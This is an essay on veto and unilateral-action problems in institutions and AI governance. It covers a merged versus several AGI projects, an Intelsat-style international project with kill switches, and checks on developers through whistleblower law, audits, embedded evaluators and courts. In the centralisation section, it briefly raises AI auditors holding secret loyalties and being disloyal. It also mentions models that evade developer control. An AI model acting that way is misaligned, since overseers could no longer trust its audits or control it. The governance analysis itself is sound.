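The best-known example of a universal veto comes from the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth. Any member of its parliament, the Sejm, could end the session by shouting "I do not allow!", and from the mid-17th century this also cancelled every law the session had already passed. The nobles considered themselves equals, and each deputy represented a region, so they thought it unfair for a majority to overrule even one deputy.

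About 150 Sejms met between 1573 and 1763, and 53 of them passed no laws. The veto disrupted 32 of those. In the three decades around the reign of Augustus III, only one session passed any legislation.

The rule had done less damage at first, because colleagues often persuaded or frightened objectors into backing down. Later, Russia and Prussia found that they could stop almost any reform by bribing a deputy. A veto is cheap to buy when every member holds one, because the buyer has to corrupt only one of them. If a foreign power has a 1% chance of corrupting each member of a chamber of 150, it has a 78% chance of corrupting at least one.

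The veto was only one cause of the Commonwealth's decline. Twenty-one of the 53 failed Sejms failed in other ways. Great landowners were often stronger than the central government, and the country had powerful neighbours who wanted its territory. Poland abolished the veto in 1791, but over the next four years its neighbours divided up what was left of the country. The veto also had some merit, because it restrained kings when much of Europe was moving towards absolute monarchy.

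Poles could get around the veto by convening a "confederated" Sejm, which could decide by majority. One such Sejm adopted the constitution that abolished the veto, but another, under pressure from Russia and Prussia, approved the 1793 partition of Poland. A procedure for escaping deadlock can therefore serve whoever controls the assembly.

Companies can create similar vetoes by accident. Until the early 1990s, any department head at IBM could object to a company-wide plan by declaring a "non-concur", and the dispute might then take months to move up the hierarchy.

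### The World Trade Organization's missing judges

The World Trade Organization lost its appeals court because appointments to it required a consensus of member governments, which let any one of them block an appointment. The court, called the Appellate Body, was meant to have seven members, three of whom heard each case. From 2017 the United States blocked every appointment, and by December 2019 only one member was left, too few to hear an appeal. A government that lost a case could then keep the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that no one could hear.

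This shows that a single veto holder can disable an institution without changing its rules or persuading anyone. But the dispute itself began because American governments of both parties objected that the judges exceeded their mandate, treated their own past rulings as binding and took longer than the 90 days allowed. Letting a majority appoint judges over American objections would not necessarily have saved the court, because the US might then have ignored their rulings or left the organisation.

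The case also shows that a reform can remove one veto and leave another. Under the earlier trade system, a losing government could block the ruling against it. The WTO's founders reversed this, so that a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. But they still let any member veto the appointment of judges, so the US could block appointments even though it could no longer block rulings.

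### When anyone may act

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses groups in which any member can act for everyone. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits would do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

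Their argument has four steps:

1. Several people can each take some action, and each will take it only if they believe it would do more good than harm.
2. Each estimates its value with some error. The errors are random, so nobody leans towards acting.
3. If the action is in fact harmful, each person has some probability p of wrongly judging it beneficial.
4. It takes only one such mistake. With N people judging independently, the probability that somebody acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches certainty as N grows.

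If any one of ten people can act alone, and each has an independent 5% chance of misjudging, the harmful act happens about 40% of the time. This is the reverse of Condorcet's jury theorem. A larger group's average judgement tends to be better, but its most optimistic member tends to be further from the truth, and that member decides whether the act happens.

Bostrom and colleagues treat vetoes as the same problem in reverse, because the most pessimistic member can then block everyone else. The table uses the figures from both examples.

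| People with the power | A needed measure passes, if all must consent | A harmful act happens, if anyone may act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5% |
| 3 | 73% | 14% |
| 7 | 48% | 30% |
| 10 | 35% | 40% |
| 20 | 12% | 64% |

These figures assume independence, which real groups lack. If ten AI developers rely on similar safety tests, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the chance of a harmful act will be between 5% and 40%. Similarly, ten veto holders who read the same report will pass a needed measure between 35% and 90% of the time.

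Acting alone isn't always bad. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the argument, points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history doesn't clearly support their call for conformity. Many discoveries and reforms began with someone most contemporaries would have stopped. Their argument is most persuasive for actions that are irreversible and mainly endanger other people, such as publishing the full files of a dangerous AI model.

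### The case for a single AI project

Some people would deal with this danger by merging the leading developers. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a US commission called in 2024 for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is roughly AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people can do.

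If five developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one releases it is 23%. A merged project that judged as well as each of the five would reduce this to 5%. But the merger would increase the risk if the lack of competitors made the project so careless or secretive that it erred more than 23% of the time.

A merger should also reduce racing. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson agree that companies might neglect safety to get ahead of each other, and that a single project would have no Western competitor. But they doubt the improvement would be large, because teams inside the project could still race each other, and regulation could slow companies down without a merger. Competition can also improve safety, because companies examine each other's products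 and want to look more responsible than their rivals.

The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's computing power in one project might give the US a longer lead, and so more time to pause when its systems became dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own projects. Politicians who had justified the Western project as a way to beat China would also find it hard to explain a pause.

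A single project might be easier to protect from theft, since there would be fewer security systems to break into and more money to spend on each. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a report by the research organisation RAND that found companies may need government help to keep a determined state from stealing their models. But the government could help several companies, and thieves would have more reason to attack a single project that held everything.

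Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay about the dangers of a single AI project, grants that scattered development may make it harder to agree on high safety standards.

### The case for several

A single project would also give more power to anyone who captured it. They would control the most capable AI in the West, whereas someone who captured one of five equal companies would still face the other four. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could in effect become a world government if its systems then improved fast enough.

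Hadshar and Davidson expect a merged project to work more closely with the US government than several companies would, partly because several companies would have to share one president's attention. The project would gain the government's resources, and the project and the government would become less able to restrain each other. Everyone else would probably have weaker AI, because a project without competitors has less reason to sell its best systems soon or at low prices.

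No rival would be able to check a merged project's work either. If several developers were at a similar level, one company's systems could monitor another's. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups adds that outsiders might have to rely on a merged project to audit its own systems for secret loyalties, and that the AI systems doing the audits might themselves be disloyal.

A merged project could have internal checks and let other companies sell access to its models. But Forethought points out that these would be policy choices, whereas a company with competitors has to sell good products to survive. Once the project was powerful enough, its leaders could reverse them.

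Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear whether merging would be good, but their best guess is that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. They say this guess depends partly on how they weigh different dangers. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI systems with the wrong goals below 10%, and somebody who put it much higher might reasonably accept more concentration in exchange for less racing. They rely more on argument than on evidence, since nobody has ever merged an industry like this one.

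They also reject the claim that a merger is inevitable. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, the revenue could still pay for two projects.

Forethought recommends avoiding centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If governments merge the projects anyway, it recommends oversight by legislators and courts, ideally with help from allied countries, and a partnership with private companies rather than full nationalisation. No official should be able to make too many decisions alone.

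There are also compromises between one project and several. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a central project that would only train and test the basic models, leaving several companies to adapt and sell them. Alternatively, companies could remain separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable system. The second idea seems more promising as a remedy for fragmentation. It would give one body a veto over the most dangerous step without giving it ownership of the technology, and the companies would still have reason to expose each other's mistakes. But the central body would need to know enough to judge when to refuse, and the companies would try to influence it.

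### Lessons from international institutions

Governments face a similar choice between one international body for AI and many. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, compared central institutions with looser arrangements in trade, the environment and other areas. (By "fragmentation" they mean a patchwork of organisations with different members and rules, which may still be able to act.)

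Separate organisations can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, encouraged countries to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases and so created a problem for climate negotiators. Governments took nearly thirty years to agree on an amendment to address this. Having many organisations is also expensive for small countries and charities, which can't send an expert to every meeting.

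But central institutions take a long time to build. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the number of parties, because the later talks also covered services and intellectual property, but negotiators in a larger group have more people to satisfy. They may also have to weaken the rules to get important countries to join. Governments made the Paris climate agreement much less demanding partly so that an American president could accept it without the Senate's approval.

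Both centralised and fragmented governance are vulnerable to capture. Lobbyists can concentrate their efforts on a single central body. Having many bodies favours countries and companies rich enough to send people to all of them, and it lets powerful governments move a dispute to whichever body suits them.

Cihon and colleagues cite the WTO as a central body so strong that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with it. Two months before they presented their paper, the WTO's Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals. Its halt supports their other main point, that a central institution can be brittle, and that a bad one may be "a fate worse than fragmentation" because it gets in the way of anything better. They recommend watching whether existing organisations fill the gaps between them before committing to a single body.

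A commentary from Chatham House, a British policy institute, is more pessimistic about the patchwork. It argues that binding international agreements on much of AI are nearly impossible at present, because rival powers don't trust each other and countries seeking growth don't want restrictions. A serious accident might weaken their vetoes. But governments in a crisis often create bad rules quickly, so working out a good design beforehand has some value.

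### How Intelsat worked

The most detailed design for an international AI project takes its voting rules from Intelsat, a satellite organisation that the US, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded in 1964. By 1969, its communications system reached every continent. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Intelsat balanced American control against US allies' wish for a say.

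Votes depended on use of the system, and the US began with 60.1%. Rules on new members ensured that its share could never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes on top of the US share. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the US needed at least one European ally.

On some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members hadn't agreed after 60 days. The Europeans could delay a launch but not block it forever, and the US still had to win over at least one other member. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

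These terms were interim. To get a quick agreement and control over the early choices, the US accepted that it would renegotiate them later, when it expected to be less dominant. The permanent terms took effect in 1973 and capped the US share of votes at 40%. COMSAT, an American company, had managed the system from the start and continued to do so during a transition that lasted until 1979.

### An Intelsat for AGI

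Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model, while acknowledging that many of the details are probably wrong. The project would have nine founding countries. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance: the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are included for their part in making advanced chips. The plan leaves out Taiwan, despite its importance to the chip industry, to make it easier for China to join later.

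The US would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that behave well, for example by not training advanced models on their own, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be allocated by equity, except that companies could buy only non-voting shares.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include which company builds the AI, what limits govern its values, and when to deploy a model or release its files. Members would agree not to train the most advanced models anywhere else.

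The project would also have physical safeguards to stop the US from taking it over once it has built AGI. Half of the data centres would be outside the US, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches. Each founding country would keep part of the encrypted model, and at least six would have to cooperate to unlock it.

Forethought tentatively favours this plan over a purely American project, because governments that fear each other will insist on checks. It worries that decisions would be slow and that the plan would concentrate too much power compared with well-regulated private companies.

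### What the design leaves open

The draft treaty attached to the plan leaves out the vital rule about founders. It requires only two-thirds of the votes, and doesn't make clear whether that means two-thirds of the votes that exist or of all the shares. Suppose companies buy the whole 23%, and the 10% for well-behaved countries carries no votes because those countries aren't members. The founders then hold all the votes. If the threshold is two-thirds of existing votes, the US has 52 out of 67, or 78%, and can make every major decision alone. If it is two-thirds of all shares, the nine founders have only 67% between them, and almost any one of them could block a decision.

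Even with the rule about founders, the US would have a strong position. With its four Five Eyes allies, it would have five founders' votes and need only one more. It could offer chips or military protection in return for that vote, and a secret offer would be collusion. The list of major decisions also doesn't mention appointing the person who runs the project day to day, so the US could presumably choose that person by simple majority. The American president would probably control the US vote, so an international project could still depend heavily on one leader.

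The company that builds the AI could also gain real authority. COMSAT, an American company, knew the satellites much better than most of the governments it served, and an AI developer would probably have a larger knowledge advantage over a board of diplomats.

It isn't clear how the kill switches would work. If each founder could use one alone, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly doing so in a given crisis, somebody would shut the project down needlessly in 37% of crises. A founder could also threaten a shutdown unless the others met its demands. If all nine had to agree, and each approved a needed shutdown 90% of the time, the shutdown would happen only 39% of the time. Requiring any three of the nine to agree would avoid both extremes, though the US might still cut off the switches for data centres on its own territory.

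The promise to renegotiate may be weaker than it was for satellites. The US expected its lead in satellites to shrink, so it gave up future influence that it thought it would lose anyway. Forethought notes that the US may be less willing to make that trade if AI increases its dominance. Sharing the technology also gives more people the chance to leak it. A reader of the forum version of the report, *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, thought this risk alone might make the idea unworkable.

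### Getting a decision out of a divided body

A deadline ends a deadlock only if something happens when it passes. Intelsat's members knew that the threshold would fall after 60 days, so a government that wanted concessions had a reason to settle before then. The WTO made its rulings take effect by default. The council of seven could treat a request to release a model as refused unless the council approves it within a month, and let an urgent repair go ahead unless the council votes to block it within two days.

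Members who prefer the default outcome benefit when the council fails to decide. If the default is to block a release, members who oppose the release could win by missing meetings, so the council should publish absences. It should also choose whichever default would do less damage if it turned out to be wrong.

Appointments need a deadline too. If the council hasn't filled a vacancy within three months, an outside body could fill it. Letting the departing member stay until everyone agrees on a successor would give that member's allies a reason never to agree.

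Requiring a qualified majority, which is more than half but less than everyone, can prevent most accidental vetoes. If only eight of the ten people in the earlier example have to approve a needed repair, it passes 93% of the time instead of 35%. Bribery and blackmail also become harder, because blocking the repair now takes three people instead of one. The right number of required approvals depends on how harmful a wrong approval would be compared with a wrong refusal.

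Bodies with an even number of members also need a rule for ties. If six members are each as likely to vote yes as no, they will split three to three 31% of the time. Giving the chair an extra vote settles ties quickly, but it would let the chair decide nearly a third of the council's closest questions. A council worried about domination could instead let the default stand, or ask someone the members chose before the dispute began to break the tie.

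### Agreeing not to act alone

When many people can each do something dangerous, they can agree that nobody will do it without the others. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that they first share their evidence, because somebody who learns why nine others decided against it may change their mind. This won't always settle the matter, and sometimes sharing the evidence is itself dangerous.

They also describe a remedy that requires no communication. Each actor imagines being the only one in favour and asks what that would suggest about their own estimate. In one version of their model, the actors' errors have a standard deviation of 1, and a lone actor should go ahead whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. With two actors, each should go ahead only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. The calculation assumes that the others follow the same rule and that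 everyone knows roughly how many others there are.

A rule that requires one other person's agreement is easier to follow. In the example of ten people who each have a 5% chance of error, the chance of a harmful act falls from 40% to about 9% if two of them must make the same mistake. AI developers could promise not to release a model above a certain level of ability until a second developer, or a joint testing body, had examined the evidence and agreed. They would need legal advice first, because competition authorities may object when rivals agree to delay their products.

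The promise is weakest against the developer it is meant to restrain, the one most confident that its model is safe. That developer will be the most tempted to ignore the others and will probably regard them as timid. Within one organisation, splitting the keys to a model between several people makes the promise harder to break. Where several companies are involved, regulators or large customers could penalise a company for a release that no other company had approved. A developer should still keep the right to halt its own models alone, because halting needlessly does less harm than failing to halt when necessary.

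## Checks held by staff, auditors, courts and governments

Some checks have to be held by people whom the leaders can't dismiss or outvote. Suppose the council of seven must hear from an auditor before every release. The rule achieves little if the chair picks and pays the auditor, or if four members collude, because they can ignore the auditor's findings or repeal the rule.

Staff, auditors, courts and governments could all check leaders' power, though leaders have some influence over each of them. How effective they are depends on what they can find out, what they can compel, and who pays or appoints them. Those who know most about a problem often have the least power to stop it. An engineer may know exactly what is wrong with a model but have no say in its release. A judge can forbid the release but knows only what the parties to a lawsuit bring to court.

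### What employees can safely report

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, forbids frontier AI developers to punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to deal with it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the risk is real. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

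Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and share its reports with their officers and directors every quarter. They don't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. That exception helps an honest board learn about a bad chief executive, but it helps much less if several directors are colluding, because the accused person's allies still see the report.

*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research organisation LawAI, identifies several gaps in the California law. When a catastrophic risk involves no legal violation, the law protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" who report it, and it is unclear how broadly courts will read that phrase. Contractors and outside evaluators are not protected, although developers often use contractors to test models. The risk must also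 be that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors as well as employees, and protects people who report a significant danger to even one person.

The definition of catastrophic risk is also poorly suited to threats from within a company. It covers a model that gives expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, one that commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and one that evades the control of its developer or user. An executive who uses an obedient model to take over the company may fit none of these, because the model is under control and a human is directing it.

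An employee who discovered such a plan would be safer reporting it if the plan also broke a law. SB 53 makes this possible by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A board could write into the framework that two teams must approve any access to an unrestricted model. An executive who bypassed them would then put the company in breach of the law, and any employee could report that to the government with legal protection.

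A report doesn't compel anybody to act. According to LawAI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company hasn't broken the law, and the state's emergency office, which receives incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000. A company counts as a large developer only if it takes in more than $500 million a year, so even the smallest takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. The whistleblower's right to sue for damages is probably a stronger deterrent.

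A dispute at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 shows another gap. OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC article reposted by the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but SB 53's protections cover reports to officials and certain colleagues, not to private evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. If that is true, the dismissals could weaken outside evaluation even if OpenAI was justified.

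### What employees can do together

A large group of employees can supply information, as a single whistleblower can, and can also threaten to stop working. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026).

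The statement shows that staff at rival companies can organise in public. It is weak evidence that they can restrain their leaders, because it called for government action and didn't threaten their employers. Senior executives signed it, and *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) quotes a statement from OpenAI endorsing it. A demand that the executives opposed would be a better test.

Another letter came closer to that. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take its place. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies then urged them to resist the pressure. One company's refusal achieves little if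 a competitor will do the work. The competitor's staff can make the refusal more effective by objecting too, but only if their employer needs them.

Automation weakens the power of staff to report dangers and to walk out. If AI systems do most of the testing, fewer people see results they could report, and a walkout does less damage. The few remaining testers might each be very hard to replace, which would give each more influence, but the leader may have kept them for their loyalty.

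A whistleblower law protects people who hold certain jobs but doesn't require those jobs to exist, so it can't stop them from disappearing. A board could address this by setting a minimum number of human approvals for each stage of development, ideally in the published framework, so that any reduction in the minimum would be visible.

### Audits that the law requires

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. The annual audits start in January 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden. An auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the state's act and explain any deviations. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's attorney general and emergency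 agency.

The audit mostly checks whether a company keeps promises it wrote itself. The act requires the company to publish a framework with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the company decides where to set them. A company with lax thresholds could pass every year. But a company that later loosened its thresholds would have to publish and justify the change, so the audit can help outsiders hold it to a standard it adopted when it was more cautious.

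The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes limits on this relationship. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the results. But the auditor may still hope that the company will hire it again next year.

The auditor also cannot halt anything. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for an initial violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that expects a new model to earn $100 million a week would lose about $14 million by delaying it for a day, which is more than either penalty. The company would probably worry more about the publicity, and about a bad report turning up in a lawsuit, than about the fine.

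*Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the bill before it passed. They may simply have wanted their competitors to face the same rules. Congress could override the audit requirement before the first audit takes place. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas including third-party auditing. In November 2026, one of the bill's two sponsors proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

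### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, but no law requires either company to keep its promise.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it was giving employee-level access to its models to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions for matters such as customer data and model architecture.

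Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold its equity or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough not to depend on any one customer, but it still has an interest in keeping its partnership with Anthropic.

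In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026), the blogger SE Gyges argued that METR could not be a meaningful check either. Gyges objected that METR has too few people, that its staff have close social ties to AI companies (which METR acknowledges), and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. The last objection is the most serious. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank can't revoke its supervisors' authority.

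Revocable access can still be useful. METR can't stop misconduct itself, but if Anthropic expelled it, the evaluators could say so publicly, and directors, customers and officials would have good reason to suspect trouble. However, a leader could avoid a public expulsion by keeping the most sensitive work away from the evaluators. Six people would have trouble noticing what was missing, even with good access.

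OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed that one-page document on 29 September. They agreed that each company would have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the auditors' reports. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord has no legal force, doesn't define independence and doesn't require companies to publish audit results. The accord also doesn't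 specify what a board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to aim for a first meeting of the board committee by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. SpaceX, which owns xAI, took part. A committee there could be a weak check even with excellent members, because Elon Musk has the votes to replace the directors.

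| Arrangement | Legal force | Who chooses the auditor? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits | Law | The developer | Begin in January 2028, unless Congress intervenes |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Voluntary | Anthropic | METR's team has access |
| OpenAI's assessors | Voluntary | OpenAI | Agreements with four organisations |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Not specified, so in practice the company | Auditors due by 31 December |

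### Who should choose and pay an auditor?

Nobody has run an experiment on AI auditors, but the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran one on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. They reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required certain factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year and report to the state regulator, but the factories chose and paid the auditors.

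The trial covered 473 factories and lasted two years. The researchers randomly selected about half of the factories for a new system with four features:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Another team repeated a random sample of the measurements to check them.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

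Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors were inventing or adjusting numbers rather than measuring badly. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

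The new system changed several things at once, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the factory and how much from the repeated measurements. This matters for AI because some of these changes would be easier to copy than others.

Random assignment needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had many firms that could measure smoke, but few organisations can judge whether a frontier model has a hidden dangerous ability, and some of those already work for the developers. A regulator could still choose auditors from a short approved list. Paying auditors from a central fund would be easier. Illinois already lets its emergency agency charge large developers fees to cover administering the act, so the state could extend these fees to pay auditors.

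Measurements are harder to repeat for AI than for smoke, but a second team could rerun a random sample of a developer's safety tests on the same model. An auditor who expected this check would be less willing to accept a company's summary. Safety reports also contain many judgements, such as whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which the second team could not easily repeat.

The Gujarat result also depended on a regulator that could punish polluters, which gave factories a reason to clean up once auditors reported honestly. The voluntary AI arrangements have no such regulator, so better auditors might produce more accurate reports without making the developers any safer.

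### Musk's lawsuit, and who can sue next

Courts have power that auditors lack, but somebody with the right to sue must first bring a case. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money in its early years, sued, claiming that its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. A federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). The jury found that he had sued too late, so the verdict didn't settle whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed that purpose.

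A time limit on lawsuits helps a leader who gains power gradually, because by the time the pattern is obvious, the earliest steps may be too old for a court to consider. The limit is still reasonable, because memories fade and companies need to know when they can no longer be sued.

The lawsuit still revealed a good deal. Ilya Sutskever had to testify under oath about his memo on Altman, and former directors testified that Altman had misled them. OpenAI had published only a summary of its own review of the same events. A court can thus force people to disclose information even in a case that ends without any order against the company. Lawsuits are expensive, though, and this one worked because a very rich man who owned a competing AI developer was willing to pay for it. Most people with a grievance against OpenAI lack his money and his commercial interest in the outcome.

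Few other people have standing, the legal right to bring such a case. The public benefits from a charity, but members of the public usually can't sue to enforce its purpose, and neither can most donors once they have given their money. Enforcement is mainly the job of state attorneys general. Some states also let a charity's directors or officers sue, but they are often the people whose conduct is in question.

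In a public benefit corporation, the right to sue belongs to shareholders. Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are incorporated, lets holders of 2% of the shares sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough. If Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion, $2 million is about one part in 750,000 of the company, so far more investors could sue there than at SpaceX.

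Shareholders who sued directors over a release decision would rarely win. Delaware law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgement might approve, which covers most releases and most refusals to release. People who own no shares can't bring such a suit, even if the company promised to benefit them. They might have other claims if a model injured them, but only after the harm.

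State attorneys general are therefore the most important legal guardians of OpenAI's charitable purpose. They can demand documents and go to court, and the company neither pays nor appoints them. California's attorney general used this position to obtain the committee that can halt a release. But attorneys general can also agree to relax the conditions they have demanded. Jesse Fried told Gioino that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to change its 2025 agreement when its structure made a share sale difficult. California and Delaware both elect their attorneys general, who might find it hard to refuse a large employer, or might attack an unpopular company to win votes.

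### When the government is the dominant leader

Governments can see and compel more than anyone else. California, for example, requires large developers to send its emergency office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The public may never hear about these models. A national government can also inspect a data centre, forbid a release or arrest an executive.

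The officials who oversee AI developers may themselves need restraining. A president with authority over the most capable models could use it to get help with surveillance, propaganda or a war, and a company that refused would be disobeying its regulator. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests how this might work. Defenders of the Pentagon can make a serious argument that an elected government, not a private company, should decide how the armed forces use technology. But a president with much worse intentions would have the same power to punish a refusal.

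An employee who fears that a lawful federal project is dangerous cannot rely on SB 53's protection for reporting catastrophic risks. The act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activity, and the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

One check is to divide oversight among governments. State attorneys general don't work for the president, and *AGs Push Congress To Regulate AI But Not Preempt State Laws* (Steele, 2026) reports that nearly half of them asked Congress in September 2026 to regulate AI without overriding state laws. The federal executive has been trying to override some of those laws, and a 2025 executive order created a task force solely to challenge them in court. The privacy group EPIC disputes the president's authority to cancel state law, according to Broadband Breakfast.

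Megan Stokes, of a technology trade association, told Capitol News Illinois that conflicting state laws are expensive to follow and will hurt start-ups (CBS News, *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*). California already allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while Illinois allows 72 hours. A company can meet both deadlines by following the stricter one, but it could not obey both states if one required it to publish something that the other required it to keep secret.

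### Experts who work for legislatures and courts

Legislatures and courts can restrain an executive only if they understand what it is doing. Without that understanding, a legislature that funds a secret AI project must rely for information on the agency that runs it, much as a part-time board relies on the chief executive's staff. Even in California, the attorney general and the emergency office decide whether to send incident and whistleblower reports to the state legislature.

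Stix and colleagues recommend that developers share information about the abilities and safeguards of their internal systems with relevant government agencies. If those agencies all answer to the president, sharing the information would increase the president's power without giving Congress any more insight into the systems. A team that worked for Congress could receive the same information and examine the models itself, with access like METR's. Members of both parties would need to appoint the team, or the majority could use it against opponents.

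In 1972 Congress created something similar for technology in general, the Office of Technology Assessment, with a governing board split evenly between the parties and between the two chambers. The office wrote hundreds of reports on subjects from nuclear weapons to computing. Its balanced board didn't protect it when a new majority stopped funding it in 1995 to save about $20 million a year. Funding such an office for several years at a time would at least delay a hostile majority that wanted to close it.

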